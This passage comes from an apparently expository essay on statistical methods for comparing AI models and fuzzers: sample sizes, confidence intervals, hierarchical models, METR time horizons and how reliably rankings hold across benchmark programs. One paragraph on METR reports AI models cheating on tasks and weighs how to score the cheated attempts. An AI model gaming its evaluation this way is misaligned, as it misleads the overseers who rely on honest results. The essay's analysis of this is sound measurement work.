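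Items from the same software project are much less alike than variants of a template. On SWE-bench Verified, differences between the 12 projects account for about 3.4% of the variance in a typical system's results. This small share still matters because the projects average about 40 items each. If all 12 were the same size, the design effect would be about 2.4, and the standard error of A's 70% would rise from 2.05 to 3.2 points for a reader drawing conclusions about other projects. The real projects differ in size, which raises the standard error further.

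Clustered methods are unreliable when a benchmark has few groups, because they have little data on how much groups differ. Qiu tested intervals computed by resampling whole projects, using 40-item samples from SWE-bench Verified. When the items came from two projects, 53% of the nominal 95% intervals contained the full-benchmark score, and when they came from a single project, none did. Widening the ordinary interval to account for within-project correlation, estimated from other systems' public results, raised coverage to 94–95%. This correction was too small for pass@16, the chance of solving an item at least once in 16 attempts, so it needs a separate check for such measures.

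### How many items a comparison needs

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real difference of a given size. To detect a difference δ between two systems, an evaluator needs

n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

independent items. The value of z_α/2 is 1.96 if the evaluator accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm, and z_β is 0.84 for a power of 80%. The middle bracket is the variance of the paired difference on one item: ω² is the part that comes from differences between items, σ_A² and σ_B² are the parts from run-to-run variation, and K_A and K_B are the numbers of runs.

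With one run per system, the bracket is the 0.0891 from the paired comparison, and the formula gives 2.8² × 0.0891/0.03², or about 780 items. The 500 items in the example give a power of only about 61%. They would reach 80% only for a true difference of at least 3.7 points. The number of items needed rises quickly if the systems disagree more often:

| How the systems compare | Variance per item | Items needed for a 3-point difference |
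|---|---|---|
| Same items, 45 disagreements per 500 | 0.089 | about 780 |
| Same items, 105 disagreements per 500 | 0.209 | about 1,820 |
| Separate items for each system | 0.407 | about 3,550 per system |

In a similar hypothetical example, Miller calculates that 969 items are needed, and he suggests that new benchmarks contain at least 1,000. For a benchmark of 198 items, the size of GPQA Diamond, he calculates that running each system ten times instead of once would lower the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points, which is still larger than the gap between many competing models.

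On multiple-choice items that a model answers without reasoning first, the evaluator can avoid run-to-run variation by recording the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce this variation, unless the low temperature is itself of interest. In his example, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its probability of being right is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 across items. At temperature 0 the model always picks the more probable answer, so each of these probabilities becomes 0 or 1. This removes run-to-run variation but triples the variance between items, which extra runs cannot reduce, from 1/12 to 1/4.

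### Small benchmarks

Many newer benchmarks have far fewer than 1,000 items, because specialists have to write and check them. The normal approximation is unreliable with so few items, most obviously when scores are near 0% or 100%. If a system solves 30 out of 30 items, s̄(1 − s̄) is zero, and the interval contains only 100%.

The Wilson interval avoids this. It contains every true rate p for which the observed score would lie within 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error comes from p itself and not from the observed score. With z = 1.96, its limits are

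(s̄ + z²/2n ± z × √(s̄(1 − s̄)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

| Result | Normal approximation | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 350 of 500 | 66.0% to 74.0% | 65.8% to 73.9% |
| 29 of 30 | 90.2% to 103.1% | 83.3% to 99.4% |
| 30 of 30 | 100% to 100% | 88.6% to 100% |
| 0 of 100 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 3.7% |

The last row is typical of safety tests. If a model gives no harmful answer in 100 attempts, its true rate of harmful answers could still be about 3%. At that rate, the chance of 100 harmless answers in a row is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. (Wilson's limit is a little higher because a two-sided interval leaves only 2.5% on each side.) As a rule of thumb, zero failures in n attempts rule out rates above roughly 3/n, so an evaluator needs about 3,000 attempts without a harmful answer to show that the rate is below 0.1%. These limits hold only if the attempts are independent and resemble the requests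 the model will receive in use. Ten variations on each of ten prompts provide less evidence than 100 separate prompts, and people seeking harmful answers will not pick prompts at random.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, measured how badly the normal approximation fails. They picked 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 100%, simulated 200 sets of results for each one on benchmarks of 3, 10, 30 and 100 items, and counted how often each type of interval contained the true accuracy. At 100 items, 95% intervals from the normal approximation contained it only 92.5% of the time, so they missed it 1.5 times as often as they should. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the observed results thousands of times, were also too narrow. Wilson intervals and Bayesian credible intervals performed well.

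A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a distribution over how plausible each accuracy is before the test, and updates it with the results. Bowyer and colleagues use a prior that treats all accuracies as equally likely. After S successes in N items, the updated distribution is Beta(1 + S, 1 + N − S), and its middle 95% is the credible interval. For 30 successes in 30 items, this interval runs from 88.8% to 99.9%, close to the Wilson interval.

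With grouped items, neither the ordinary nor the clustered normal approximation was accurate on small benchmarks. Only a Bayesian model with a separate accuracy for each group had the right coverage at every size. This comparison somewhat favours the Bayesian methods, because the simulated accuracies came from the priors those methods use. When Bowyer and colleagues tested other distributions, the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the normal approximation.

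The best method for small paired comparisons is less settled. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method that models the correlation between two systems. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, ran simulations with 15 to 100 items and got better worst-case coverage from a simple older method by Bonett and Price. The Bonett and Price method adds one imaginary item that only A solves and one that only B solves, then applies almost the same formula as before. In the 500-item example it gives an interval of 0.3 to 5.7 points instead of 0.4 to 5.6, so the choice hardly matters at that size. Arawjo agrees with Bowyer and colleagues about the bootstrap and strongly advises against it below 100 items.

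None of these intervals accounts for mistakes by a model judge that marks the answers. High agreement with human markers does not solve this problem. In Arawjo's simulations of five-point ratings, false positives were most common when standard measures of agreement were 0.80 to 0.90. He recommends prediction-powered inference, in which people also mark a random sample of the items. The analyst uses that sample to estimate the model judge's average error, corrects the score by that amount, and widens the interval to reflect the uncertainty of the correction.

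### Few runs

Fuzzing researchers usually compare whole runs, often with the two-sided Mann–Whitney test, which uses only the rank order of the scores. Suppose A scores 69, 70 and 71 in three runs, and B scores 72, 73 and 74. If the systems were equally good, each of the 20 ways to assign three of the six ranks to B would be equally likely. Two of these are as extreme as the observed result, since B could have either the top three ranks or the bottom three. The p-value is therefore 2/20 = 0.10, the lowest possible with three runs per system. It would be the same if B had scored 95, 96 and 97.

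With four runs per system, there are 70 possible orders and the lowest possible p-value is 0.03. With five runs, it is 0.008. With only three runs per system, this test can't find a significant difference at the usual 5% level, so a result of "no significant difference" gives no information about the systems. A t-test on the same six scores gives p = 0.02, but it assumes that run scores follow a normal distribution, and three runs per system are too few to check this.

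Evaluators of AI models can often avoid the problem by using the marks on individual items. Three runs on 500 items give each system 1,500 marks, and the paired formula can use each system's average mark on each item, which the six run totals (three per system) don't show.

### Effect size

A p-value depends on both the size of a difference and the amount of data. With 50,000 items and the same rate of disagreement, a 0.3-point lead would be as significant as B's 3-point lead with 500 items. Readers therefore also need an effect size, which measures how large the difference is. For benchmark scores, the simplest effect size is the difference in percentage points, with its interval.

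Crash counts and other open-ended scores are harder to interpret, and fuzzing researchers often report the Vargha–Delaney A12. It is the probability that a randomly chosen run of one system beats a randomly chosen run of the other, with ties counting as half a win. The analyst calculates it by comparing every run of system B with every run of system A. If A scores 69, 70 and 71 and B scores 70.5, 73 and 75.5, B wins eight of the nine comparisons, so A12 is 0.89. A value of 0.5 means neither system tends to win.

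A12 measures how reliably one system beats the other, but not by how much. It is 1 whenever B's worst run beats A's best, whether the gap is 0.1 points or 20 points. A reader deciding whether to pay more for B also needs the difference in points.

### Comparing many systems

A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of finding a significant difference between two equally good systems. A ranking of 20 systems contains 190 pairs, so if all 20 were equally good, an analyst who tested every pair would expect nine or ten significant differences. Arawjo gives the example of a developer who tries eight models with five prompts each, which makes 40 combinations and 780 pairs.

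The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons. If A and B were two of three systems in a study, there would be three pairwise comparisons and the threshold would be 0.017, so B's lead, with a p-value of 0.025, would no longer count as significant. The correction is stricter than necessary when all systems answer the same items, because the comparisons are then strongly related. For p-values, Arawjo recommends methods that account for this, such as the Romano–Wolf procedure, which he advises using only with at least 30 items.

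The Benjamini–Hochberg method is more lenient and limits the expected share of findings that are false. The analyst sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no greater than 5% times its position divided by m, and counts it and all smaller ones as significant. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) used this method for its main tests on safety and other benchmarks. It left exploratory tests uncorrected and labelled them as such, so readers can treat them with more caution.

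Similar methods can produce intervals for ranks. The analyst first calculates an interval for the difference between every pair, wide enough that all the intervals are likely to be correct together. A system's best possible rank is one more than the number of systems that are clearly better, and its worst possible rank is the total number of systems minus those that are clearly worse. For five systems on 500 items, with a typical standard error of 2 points per difference, two scores must differ by more than about 5.6 points to be clearly different:

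| System | Score | Clearly better systems | Clearly worse systems | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 76% | 0 | 3 | 1 to 2 |
| B | 73% | 0 | 1 | 1 to 4 |
| A | 70% | 1 | 1 | 2 to 4 |
| D | 69% | 1 | 1 | 2 to 4 |
| E | 60% | 4 | 0 | 5 |

A leaderboard would list these systems as first to fifth, although only E's place is certain.

### Hierarchical models

Pairing, clustering and repeated runs each deal with one feature of the data. A hierarchical model handles them together by describing how every result came about. A simple version assumes that each system j has an ability aⱼ and each item i a difficulty dᵢ, and that

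log(p / (1 − p)) = aⱼ − dᵢ,

where p is the chance that system j solves item i. The difficulties come from a shared normal distribution whose spread the analyst estimates along with everything else. Further terms can represent topics, prompts or scaffolds.

The shared distribution allows results from one part of the data to improve estimates in another, which statisticians call partial pooling. A rough formula for the estimate in one category is

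w × (score in the category) + (1 − w) × (average of all categories), with w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n),

where τ² is the variance between categories, σ² the variance of single marks and n the number of items in the category. Suppose a system averages 40% over all categories, with a standard deviation of 15 points between them, and σ² is 0.24. If it solves both items in a two-item category, w is 0.16 and the estimate is about 49%, not 100%. In a category with 50 items, w is 0.82 and the category's own score counts for much more. Bowyer and colleagues note that FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics, had categories with fewer than three problems, where the raw percentage means very little.

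Researchers used such models long before language models became common. *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (Corani, Benavoli and colleagues, 2016) compares pairs of classification programs on many datasets at once. Its method gives the probability that two programs are practically equivalent, meaning the difference between them is too small to matter. For A and B, if differences of up to 1 point are unimportant and the analyst has no prior expectations, the paired result gives a 93% probability that B is better by more than 1 point and a 7% probability that the systems are practically equivalent. Many readers mistake a p-value for a probability of this kind.

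Two government bodies have recently promoted hierarchical models for AI evaluations. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a software framework from the UK AI Security Institute, recommends them especially for expensive agent tests with fewer than 20 results per evaluation. One of its examples combines 1,257 coding items with 6,768 reasoning items for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which solved about 47% of the coding items and 84% of the rest. A plain average over all items is about 78%, because there are far more reasoning items. The hierarchical estimate is about 66%, midway between the scores for the two domains, and has a much wider interval than the plain average.

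The midpoint suits a reader who considers coding and reasoning equally important, but averaging the two domain scores would also produce it. The model adds a wider interval, which reflects how much performance differs between domains. With only two domains, that width depends heavily on the prior.

Luettgau and colleagues also suggest treating two models as different if their intervals don't overlap, and as equivalent if one interval lies entirely inside the other. Both parts of this rule are doubtful when the models share items. The example of A and B shows that intervals can overlap a great deal even when the paired difference is significant. One interval may also lie inside the other only because both models have few results and therefore wide intervals. An interval for the difference avoids both problems.

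In the NIST report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) fitted hierarchical models to the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks. The estimates of accuracy on the wider class of items were similar to those from simple averages, but their intervals were narrower. The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions about the data, which analysts can partly check.

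NIST reports that the chemistry questions in GPQA Diamond were especially hard for the 22 models, and that the question writers' difficulty labels had little relation to how hard the questions were for the models. In another benchmark, a set of models averaged about 83% both on word problems about tables and on judging logical arguments. Compared with the logic task, their answers to the same table problem were more consistent across runs, but their success varied more between problems. To get a more precise score, an evaluator would therefore gain relatively more from adding items on the table task and from repeating runs on the logic task.

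Hierarchical models can also reduce the number of runs needed. In an example from *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026), a model of how the chance of success varies between tasks used five attempts per task and closely matched estimates from 80 attempts. This works only if the model describes the differences between tasks well, and it cannot correct for test items that are unlike the tasks a reader cares about.

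### METR's time horizons

METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, publishes a measure called the 50% time horizon, which depends heavily on such modelling choices. METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to complete it, then fits a curve relating a model's success rate to task length. The model's 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. In METR's January 2026 table, *Time Horizon 1.1*, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes.

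Small errors in a model's success rate cause large errors in its estimated time horizon, because the success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer. For example, if the success rate drops by 12.5 percentage points each time task length doubles, an error of 5 points shifts the horizon by 0.4 doublings, or about 32%.

The stated interval covers chance variation in the tasks and attempts but leaves out several other uncertainties, including the one caused by the shortage of long tasks. When a model completes most of the longest tasks, its few failures give little evidence of the task length at which its success rate falls to half, so the result depends on the assumed shape of the curve. In May 2026, METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview as "at least 16 hours" and called measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

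The fitting method can be wrong. In March 2026, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* described a correction that lowered recent models' estimated time horizons by up to 20%. Resampling the tasks could not have revealed this systematic error.

The choice of scoring rule adds further uncertainty. In June 2026 METR gave three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model had cheated, and did not consider the figures robust. An evaluator can count such attempts as failures or successes, or leave them out. On the curve described above, if a model completes half of the four-hour tasks without cheating and another 10% by cheating, its horizon is four hours when cheating counts as failure and about seven hours when it counts as success. A 95% interval calculated correctly under either rule does not include the uncertainty from choosing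 between them.

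## How fuzzer rankings change with the choice of programs

When a benchmark has hundreds of items, an analyst can use it alone to estimate how much a comparison depends on the choice of items, but fuzzing benchmarks have only perhaps twenty programs. Klees and colleagues got different results when they compared AFL with AFLFast on binutils than when they compared them on image programs. Later researchers measured how much results depend on the choice of programs by ranking the same fuzzers on different sets of programs and checking how well the rankings agreed.

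### Coverage and bugs

Bugs are rare and hard to count, so many evaluators rank fuzzers by code coverage instead. *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking* (Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman, 2022) tests whether coverage is a good substitute, using ten fuzzers and 24 C programs on FuzzBench, Google's platform for comparing fuzzers. Each fuzzer ran on each program 20 times, for 23 hours each time, which took about 13 years of processor time in total. The study measured coverage in branches, the alternative paths at each decision in a program's code. The runs produced 341,595 bug reports. Software sorted these into 409 groups, and two engineers removed duplicates by hand, leaving 235 separate bugs. The analysis covers 17 of the programs, because few or none of the fuzzers found bugs in the other seven.

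The coverage a fuzzer achieved and the number of bugs it found were very strongly correlated, with an average Spearman coefficient of 0.91. But when Böhme and colleagues ranked the ten fuzzers on each program by coverage and then by bugs found, the two rankings agreed only moderately, with a rank agreement of 0.38 after an hour and 0.49 after a day.

Both results can be true because the 0.91 comes from comparing points in time, and the 0.49 from comparing fuzzers. Suppose fuzzer A has covered 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 branches after 1, 8 and 23 hours, and has found one, two and three bugs. At the same times, fuzzer B has covered 900, 1,800 and 2,700 branches and found two, four and six bugs. For each fuzzer, the correlation between coverage and bugs is 1, but A is always ahead on coverage and B on bugs. Neither total can fall during a run, so a high correlation over time is almost inevitable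 and reveals little about which fuzzer is better.

A fuzzer can reach a faulty line without triggering the fault. For example, a line that reads the tenth entry of a list may fail only if the list has fewer than ten entries. Böhme and colleagues found that even for pairs of fuzzers that differed significantly in both coverage and bugs, the two measures usually favoured different fuzzers on 10% to 20% of the programs.

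Chance variation between runs did not seem to explain this. Two sets of 20 runs gave nearly the same coverage ranking, and going beyond 20 runs hardly improved the agreement between coverage and bugs. Böhme and three other researchers later realised they had overlooked another explanation: two rankings by bugs might also differ if they came from different programs.

### Split-half reliability

Madadi, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *In Bugs We Trust?*, tested this with split-half reliability, a measure that psychologists use to check whether the questions in a survey give consistent results. They calculated it as follows:

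1. On each program, rank the fuzzers by their average result over 20 runs.
2. Divide the programs at random into two equal halves.
3. Within each half, average each fuzzer's ranks and rank the fuzzers by these averages, breaking ties at random.
4. Calculate Spearman's ρ between the two rankings.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for up to 10,000 different splits and average the results.

The average matters because a single split can be misleading, for instance if most of the bugs are in one half. Sixteen programs can be split into halves in 6,435 ways, and eighteen programs in 24,310.

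With four programs there are only three possible splits, so the whole calculation can be done by hand. Here are some invented ranks for four fuzzers:

| Fuzzer | Program 1 | Program 2 | Program 3 | Program 4 | Average on 1 and 2 | Average on 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

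On programs 1 and 2, the fuzzers rank in the order A, C, B, D, and on programs 3 and 4 in the order B, A, C, D. The rank differences are −1 for A, 2 for B, −1 for C and 0 for D. Their squares add up to 6, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 6)/(4 × 15) = 0.4. Comparing programs 1 and 3 with 2 and 4 also gives 0.4, and comparing 1 and 4 with 2 and 3 gives 0.2. The split-half reliability is the average of the three values, 0.33.

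All the agreement in this example comes from fuzzer D, which ranks last everywhere. Without D, the first split gives a ρ of −0.5. Split-half reliability therefore depends on the fuzzers an evaluator includes as well as the programs, and adding one very weak fuzzer can raise it.

### Results on FuzzBench and Magma

Madadi and colleagues treated each fuzz driver, a small piece of code that passes the fuzzer's inputs to one part of a program, as an item. For FuzzBench, they reused data from the 2022 experiment for nine of the fuzzers and 16 drivers. For Magma, they ran eight fuzzers on 18 drivers, again 20 times for 23 hours each. FuzzBench's drivers belong to 15 programs, but Magma's belong to only nine, and six of Magma's drivers test the encryption library OpenSSL. When Madadi and colleagues repeated the analysis with whole programs as items, their interpretation changed for only one combination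 of benchmark and measure.

The table shows the average agreement between two rankings that use separate sets of drivers.

| Drivers in each set | FuzzBench, coverage | FuzzBench, bugs | Magma, coverage | Magma, bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.57 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 0.72 | 0.26 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| 9 | – | – | 0.78 | 0.60 |

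On FuzzBench, the bug ranking on one driver barely predicted the ranking on another. Even with eight drivers in each half, the rankings agreed only weakly. The fuzzer that came first on one half often came fourth to sixth on the other, and in some splits the rankings were partly reversed. Coverage rankings were much more stable on both benchmarks.

Madadi and colleagues inspected the FuzzBench data by hand and concluded that individual fuzzers do very well on some programs and badly on others. More runs on the same programs would not remove this variation. It is worse when bugs are scarce. Three of the FuzzBench programs have only one known bug each, so a fuzzer's rank on them depends on how many of its 20 runs found that bug. Magma has at least four known bugs in every program, because its makers put old bugs back into newer versions of the code. Madadi and colleagues suspect that Magma's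 bug rankings are more stable because it has more bugs per program, but they did not test this separately.

Because coverage rankings are stable, they also allow smaller experiments. On FuzzBench, a coverage ranking needed only six drivers to agree at 0.9 with the ranking on all 16, whereas a bug ranking needed 13. With all 16 drivers, coverage rankings reached 0.9 agreement with their 23-hour result after one hour, while bug rankings took 21 hours. Some of this agreement is automatic because the smaller experiment is part of the larger one.

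A ranking can have a high coefficient even when some of its places are unreliable. On Magma, coverage separated the fuzzers into two groups of four, with AFL++, MOPT, Honggfuzz and SymCC almost always ahead of the rest. If the groups were always separated but the order within each was random, the expected rank agreement would still be 0.76. The measured 0.78 is therefore good evidence about which group a fuzzer belongs to, but not about which of the top four is best.

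The fuzzers are also closely related. Six of the nine on FuzzBench are AFL or modified versions of it, and Entropic is based on LibFuzzer. Related fuzzers may perform so similarly that small differences between programs change their ranking, which lowers reliability. Large differences between families can raise it, as with the two groups on Magma. A more varied set of fuzzers might raise or lower the coefficients. All the programs are written in C or C++, and the FuzzBench programs came from versions known to contain many bugs, so the results may not apply to other languages or to programs with few bugs.

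### Estimating reliability at full size

Split-half reliability describes rankings based on half of the programs, but evaluators normally use all of them. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates how well the full benchmark's ranking would agree with a ranking from an equally large set of other programs of the same kind.

Suppose each fuzzer's average score in one half consists of a general part, which is the same on both halves, and a part that is specific to the programs in that half. If these parts have variances V and E across fuzzers, the expected agreement between the halves is γ = V/(V + E). With twice as many programs, the general part stays the same but the variance of the specific part falls to E/2. The reliability becomes V/(V + E/2), which equals

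2γ / (1 + γ).

In the hand-worked example, a split-half reliability of 0.33 gives 0.5 for all four programs. If a benchmark grows by a factor of k instead of 2, the formula is kγ / (1 + (k − 1)γ), which can also be used to estimate how many items a benchmark needs. Madadi and colleagues mention the doubling formula but report the uncorrected values because they are easier to interpret. Applying the formula to their results gives these estimates:

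| Benchmark and measure | Agreement between halves | Estimated reliability at full size | Drivers needed for a reliability of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FuzzBench, coverage | 0.84 | 0.91 | about 13 |
| FuzzBench, bugs | 0.37 | 0.54 | about 120 |
| Magma, coverage | 0.78 | 0.88 | about 23 |
| Magma, bugs | 0.60 | 0.75 | about 53 |

Even with all 16 FuzzBench drivers, a ranking of fuzzers by bugs found would agree only moderately with a ranking on 16 other drivers. A reliable bug ranking would take about 120 drivers, and they would have to resemble the existing ones.

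The formula holds exactly for average scores under simple assumptions, but these rankings use average ranks. From the single-driver agreement of 0.07 for bugs on FuzzBench, the formula predicts an agreement of 0.37 for sets of eight drivers, which matches the value Madadi and colleagues measured. For the other three columns, predictions from single drivers differ from the measured values by about 0.05 to 0.06, so the estimates in the table are approximate.

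Rankings on large AI benchmarks should be much more stable than this. Even if two single items agreed as poorly as two FuzzBench drivers do on bugs, two halves of 250 items each should still agree at about 0.95 by the same formula.

### Predicting bug rankings from coverage

Madadi and colleagues also ranked the fuzzers by coverage on one half of the items and by bugs on the other. They call the average agreement between the two rankings "proxy split-half reliability". On FuzzBench it was 0.63, compared with 0.37 when both rankings used bugs. An evaluator who wants to predict which fuzzers will find the most bugs in other programs would therefore do better to measure coverage than to count bugs.

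Coverage may be a better predictor of the bugs a fuzzer will find than its past bug count, even though the bug count directly measures what the evaluator wants to predict. Coverage adds up a fuzzer's progress over thousands of branches, while the number of bugs depends on a few rare events. Madadi and colleagues compare coverage to the time a student spends studying, and bugs to the student's exam score. The score depends partly on which topics come up and how the student feels that day, so hours of study may predict the next exam score better than the last score does.

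Classical test theory describes the effect in a formula. If c is how well the coverage and bug rankings would agree over an unlimited number of programs, the expected agreement between coverage on one half and bugs on the other is

c × √(reliability of coverage × reliability of bugs).

With c = 1, this gives √(0.84 × 0.37) = 0.56 for FuzzBench, compared with 0.37 when both rankings use bugs. Replacing one of the two unstable rankings with a stable one is enough to improve the prediction. The measured 0.63 is above this maximum, presumably because the formula fits rankings of nine fuzzers only roughly. Still, the result gives no sign that coverage and bugs would favour different fuzzers if FuzzBench had many more programs.

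On Magma, coverage predicted bug rankings on the other half barely better than bugs did, with an agreement of 0.61 compared with 0.60. Magma's bug rankings are fairly stable, so a more stable measure helps less. The formula gives 0.69 for c = 1, and the measured 0.61 would correspond to a c of about 0.9. Coverage may therefore differ slightly from bug-finding on these programs, which would offset most of its advantage in stability.

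In the 2022 experiment, the agreement of 0.49 was between coverage and bugs on the same program. Agreement between coverage on one FuzzBench driver and bugs on another was only 0.16. The two analyses treat the data slightly differently, but the drop suggests that much of the relationship between coverage and bugs is specific to a program. A fuzzer that covers more of a PDF reader's code tends to find more of that reader's bugs, but it may do no better than other fuzzers on a video decoder.

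A stable ranking doesn't necessarily reflect the property an evaluator cares about, as with the arithmetic test written in French. Madadi and colleagues showed that coverage predicts bugs in other programs, but only for fuzzers that mostly search the same way, by keeping inputs that reach new code. A new fuzzer that tested familiar code more thoroughly could find many more bugs without improving its coverage.

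There is evidence that this could matter. Böhme and colleagues found that within the first 15 minutes, fuzzers reached most of the branches they would ever cover. They also cite earlier work in which more than half the bugs appeared while coverage rose only from 90% to 94%. They advised reporting both coverage and bugs, and using at least ten programs. The later results support using more than ten, because rankings by bugs on FuzzBench would be very unreliable with only ten programs.

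Bug counts also have weaknesses as a standard for judging coverage. Google's OSS-Fuzz service, which continuously tests open-source software, found many of the known bugs in FuzzBench programs by running some of the same fuzzers, so fuzzers that find other kinds of bugs may look worse than they are. The experiments also counted only bugs that cause a crash or that automatic checks can detect, so they provide no evidence about errors such as silently returning the wrong result.

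### Program size and starting inputs

Split-half reliability shows how much a ranking depends on the choice of programs, but not which properties of the programs cause the differences. In *Explainable Fuzzer Evaluation*, Wolff, Böhme and Roychoudhury (2022) examined which properties affect the ranking of AFL, its successor AFL++, LibFuzzer and Entropic. They ranked these four fuzzers by coverage, the more stable of the two measures.

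Their simplest experiment changed only the starting inputs. All four fuzzers tested a single program, lcms. When they started with inputs that LibFuzzer had generated in earlier runs, the order from best to worst was AFL++, Entropic, AFL, LibFuzzer, and a randomly chosen AFL run had an 85% chance of beating a LibFuzzer run. When they started with inputs generated by AFL, the order became Entropic, LibFuzzer, AFL++, AFL, and AFL's chance of beating LibFuzzer fell below 1%. The rank correlation between the two orders is 0.

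All four fuzzers covered less code when they started from inputs generated by AFL, but coverage fell the most for AFL and AFL++, probably because a fuzzer gains little from inputs that resemble those it would have produced itself. Nothing else changed, so the origin of the starting inputs must have caused the new ranking. The experiment used only one program, so it does not show how common such reversals are.

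Many properties are difficult to change one at a time. Adding starting inputs, for example, usually also increases the code they cover. Wolff and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment on 11 programs, with 24 runs of 24 hours for each fuzzer on each program. For each run, they drew a new random selection of starting inputs from a large collection and gave it to all four fuzzers. They then used regression to estimate how a fuzzer's rank changed with program size and with the coverage, average size and average running time of the starting inputs.

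Program size had the largest effect. LibFuzzer's rank got worse on larger programs, while AFL++'s improved. The regression compares each fuzzer with LibFuzzer on a medium-sized program, and estimates the change in rank for AFL++ as

−1.1 + 0.12X − 0.22X,

where X is the number of places by which a program is above the median when the programs are sorted by size. Negative numbers mean a better rank. AFL++ starts 1.1 places ahead, each step up in size costs LibFuzzer 0.12 places, and the last term is the additional effect of size on AFL++. The gap between the two fuzzers is therefore 1.1 + 0.22X places. On the largest of the 11 programs, where X is 5, AFL++ would be 2.2 places ahead. On the smallest, where X is −5, the two would be level. An evaluator could thus make AFL++ look much better than LibFuzzer, or no better at all, by choosing programs of a certain size.

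Starting inputs had smaller effects. AFL did better when these inputs already covered more of the program, and LibFuzzer did worse. Entropic's rank did not change significantly with any of the properties. The effects also differed between programs. Higher initial coverage helped AFL++ relative to Entropic on a program for JPEG images, but hurt it on one that captures network traffic. A general rule about initial coverage could therefore be wrong for a particular program.

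The results for starting inputs are more convincing than those for program size because Wolff and colleagues could assign inputs at random but could not assign a size to a program. Large programs may differ from small ones in many other ways, and with 11 programs, regression cannot rule out that some related property causes the difference. Drawing inputs at random also does not separate properties that tend to occur together. Average input size and running time jointly affected rankings, and Wolff and colleagues could not tell from the data how much was due to each.

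A 2025 revision of the paper, retitled *Fuzzing*, presents the two methods as complementary. A controlled experiment can establish that one property affects the ranking, while randomisation and regression can compare many properties that researchers cannot set exactly. The data Wolff (2025) published with the revision include another controlled experiment, in which the researchers injected delays. Delays can change a program's speed without changing its size or purpose.

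*Program Feature-Based Benchmarking for Fuzz Testing*, by Miao, Kummita and colleagues, gives evaluators more control by generating programs whose features they can adjust individually. This avoids comparing large and small real programs, which differ in many ways besides size, but a result on generated programs may not carry over to real ones.

Varying the starting inputs can also reduce the computing time a benchmark needs. FuzzBench gives every run on a program the same starting inputs, and Ounjai, Wüstholz and Christakis (2023) object in *Green Fuzzer Benchmarking* that developers who test their fuzzers on it may overfit to those inputs. They instead run each fuzzer 100 times per program for 15 minutes, with a different random starting input each time. This takes at most 25 hours of running time per fuzzer and program, compared with 460 hours for 20 runs of 23 hours, and the rankings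 had a correlation of 0.82 with FuzzBench's. Because the comparison treats FuzzBench's ranking as the standard, it doesn't show which ranking is more accurate where the two differ. Shortening the runs without varying the starting inputs worked badly. Repeated runs from one input keep reaching the same parts of a program, while a new input tests the fuzzer on different parts.

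## Whether AI benchmarks of the same property agree

Benchmarks that are supposed to measure the same property should rank AI models in much the same order. Comparing separate benchmarks is a harder test than comparing two halves of one benchmark. The two halves share a format, a scoring rule and criteria for a good answer, so they can agree closely and still measure the wrong thing.

### Convergent and discriminant validity

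Tests have convergent validity if different tests of the same property rank systems similarly, and discriminant validity if tests of different properties do not just produce the same ranking. A good set of tests needs both. If ten reasoning benchmarks agree with each other but agree equally well with ten knowledge benchmarks, what they measure in common may not be reasoning.

In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed checking both at once, by measuring each of several properties with each of several methods. Suppose an evaluator tests models for refusal of harmful requests and for racial bias, and writes one multiple-choice and one free-text benchmark for each. Here are two invented sets of results:

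| Pair of benchmarks | Rank agreement if the property matters most | Rank agreement if the format matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Same property, different format | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Different property, same format | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Different property, different format | 0.1 | 0.1 |

In the right-hand column, a model's rank depends mainly on how well it handles multiple-choice questions or free text, so the benchmarks' names are misleading.

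AI benchmarks seldom come in such complete sets. Psychologists also usually compare a new test with one they have already validated, but few AI benchmarks, if any, have been validated. Desai and colleagues therefore compared whole groups of benchmarks in their study of 53 models.

### Fifty-six benchmarks in eleven groups

Desai and colleagues grouped the benchmarks by taking a short phrase from each benchmark's paper saying what it measures, then giving benchmarks with similar aims the same label. For example, they gave the label "safety detection" to both a "content safety dataset" and a test of "safety discrimination capabilities". For benchmarks from HELM, an earlier large comparison of language models, they used HELM's categories where these existed. The 17 capability benchmarks fell under four labels: reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarisation. The 39 safety benchmarks fell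 under seven: refusal, over-refusal (refusing harmless requests), safety detection, bias, ethics, privacy and unsafe behaviour.

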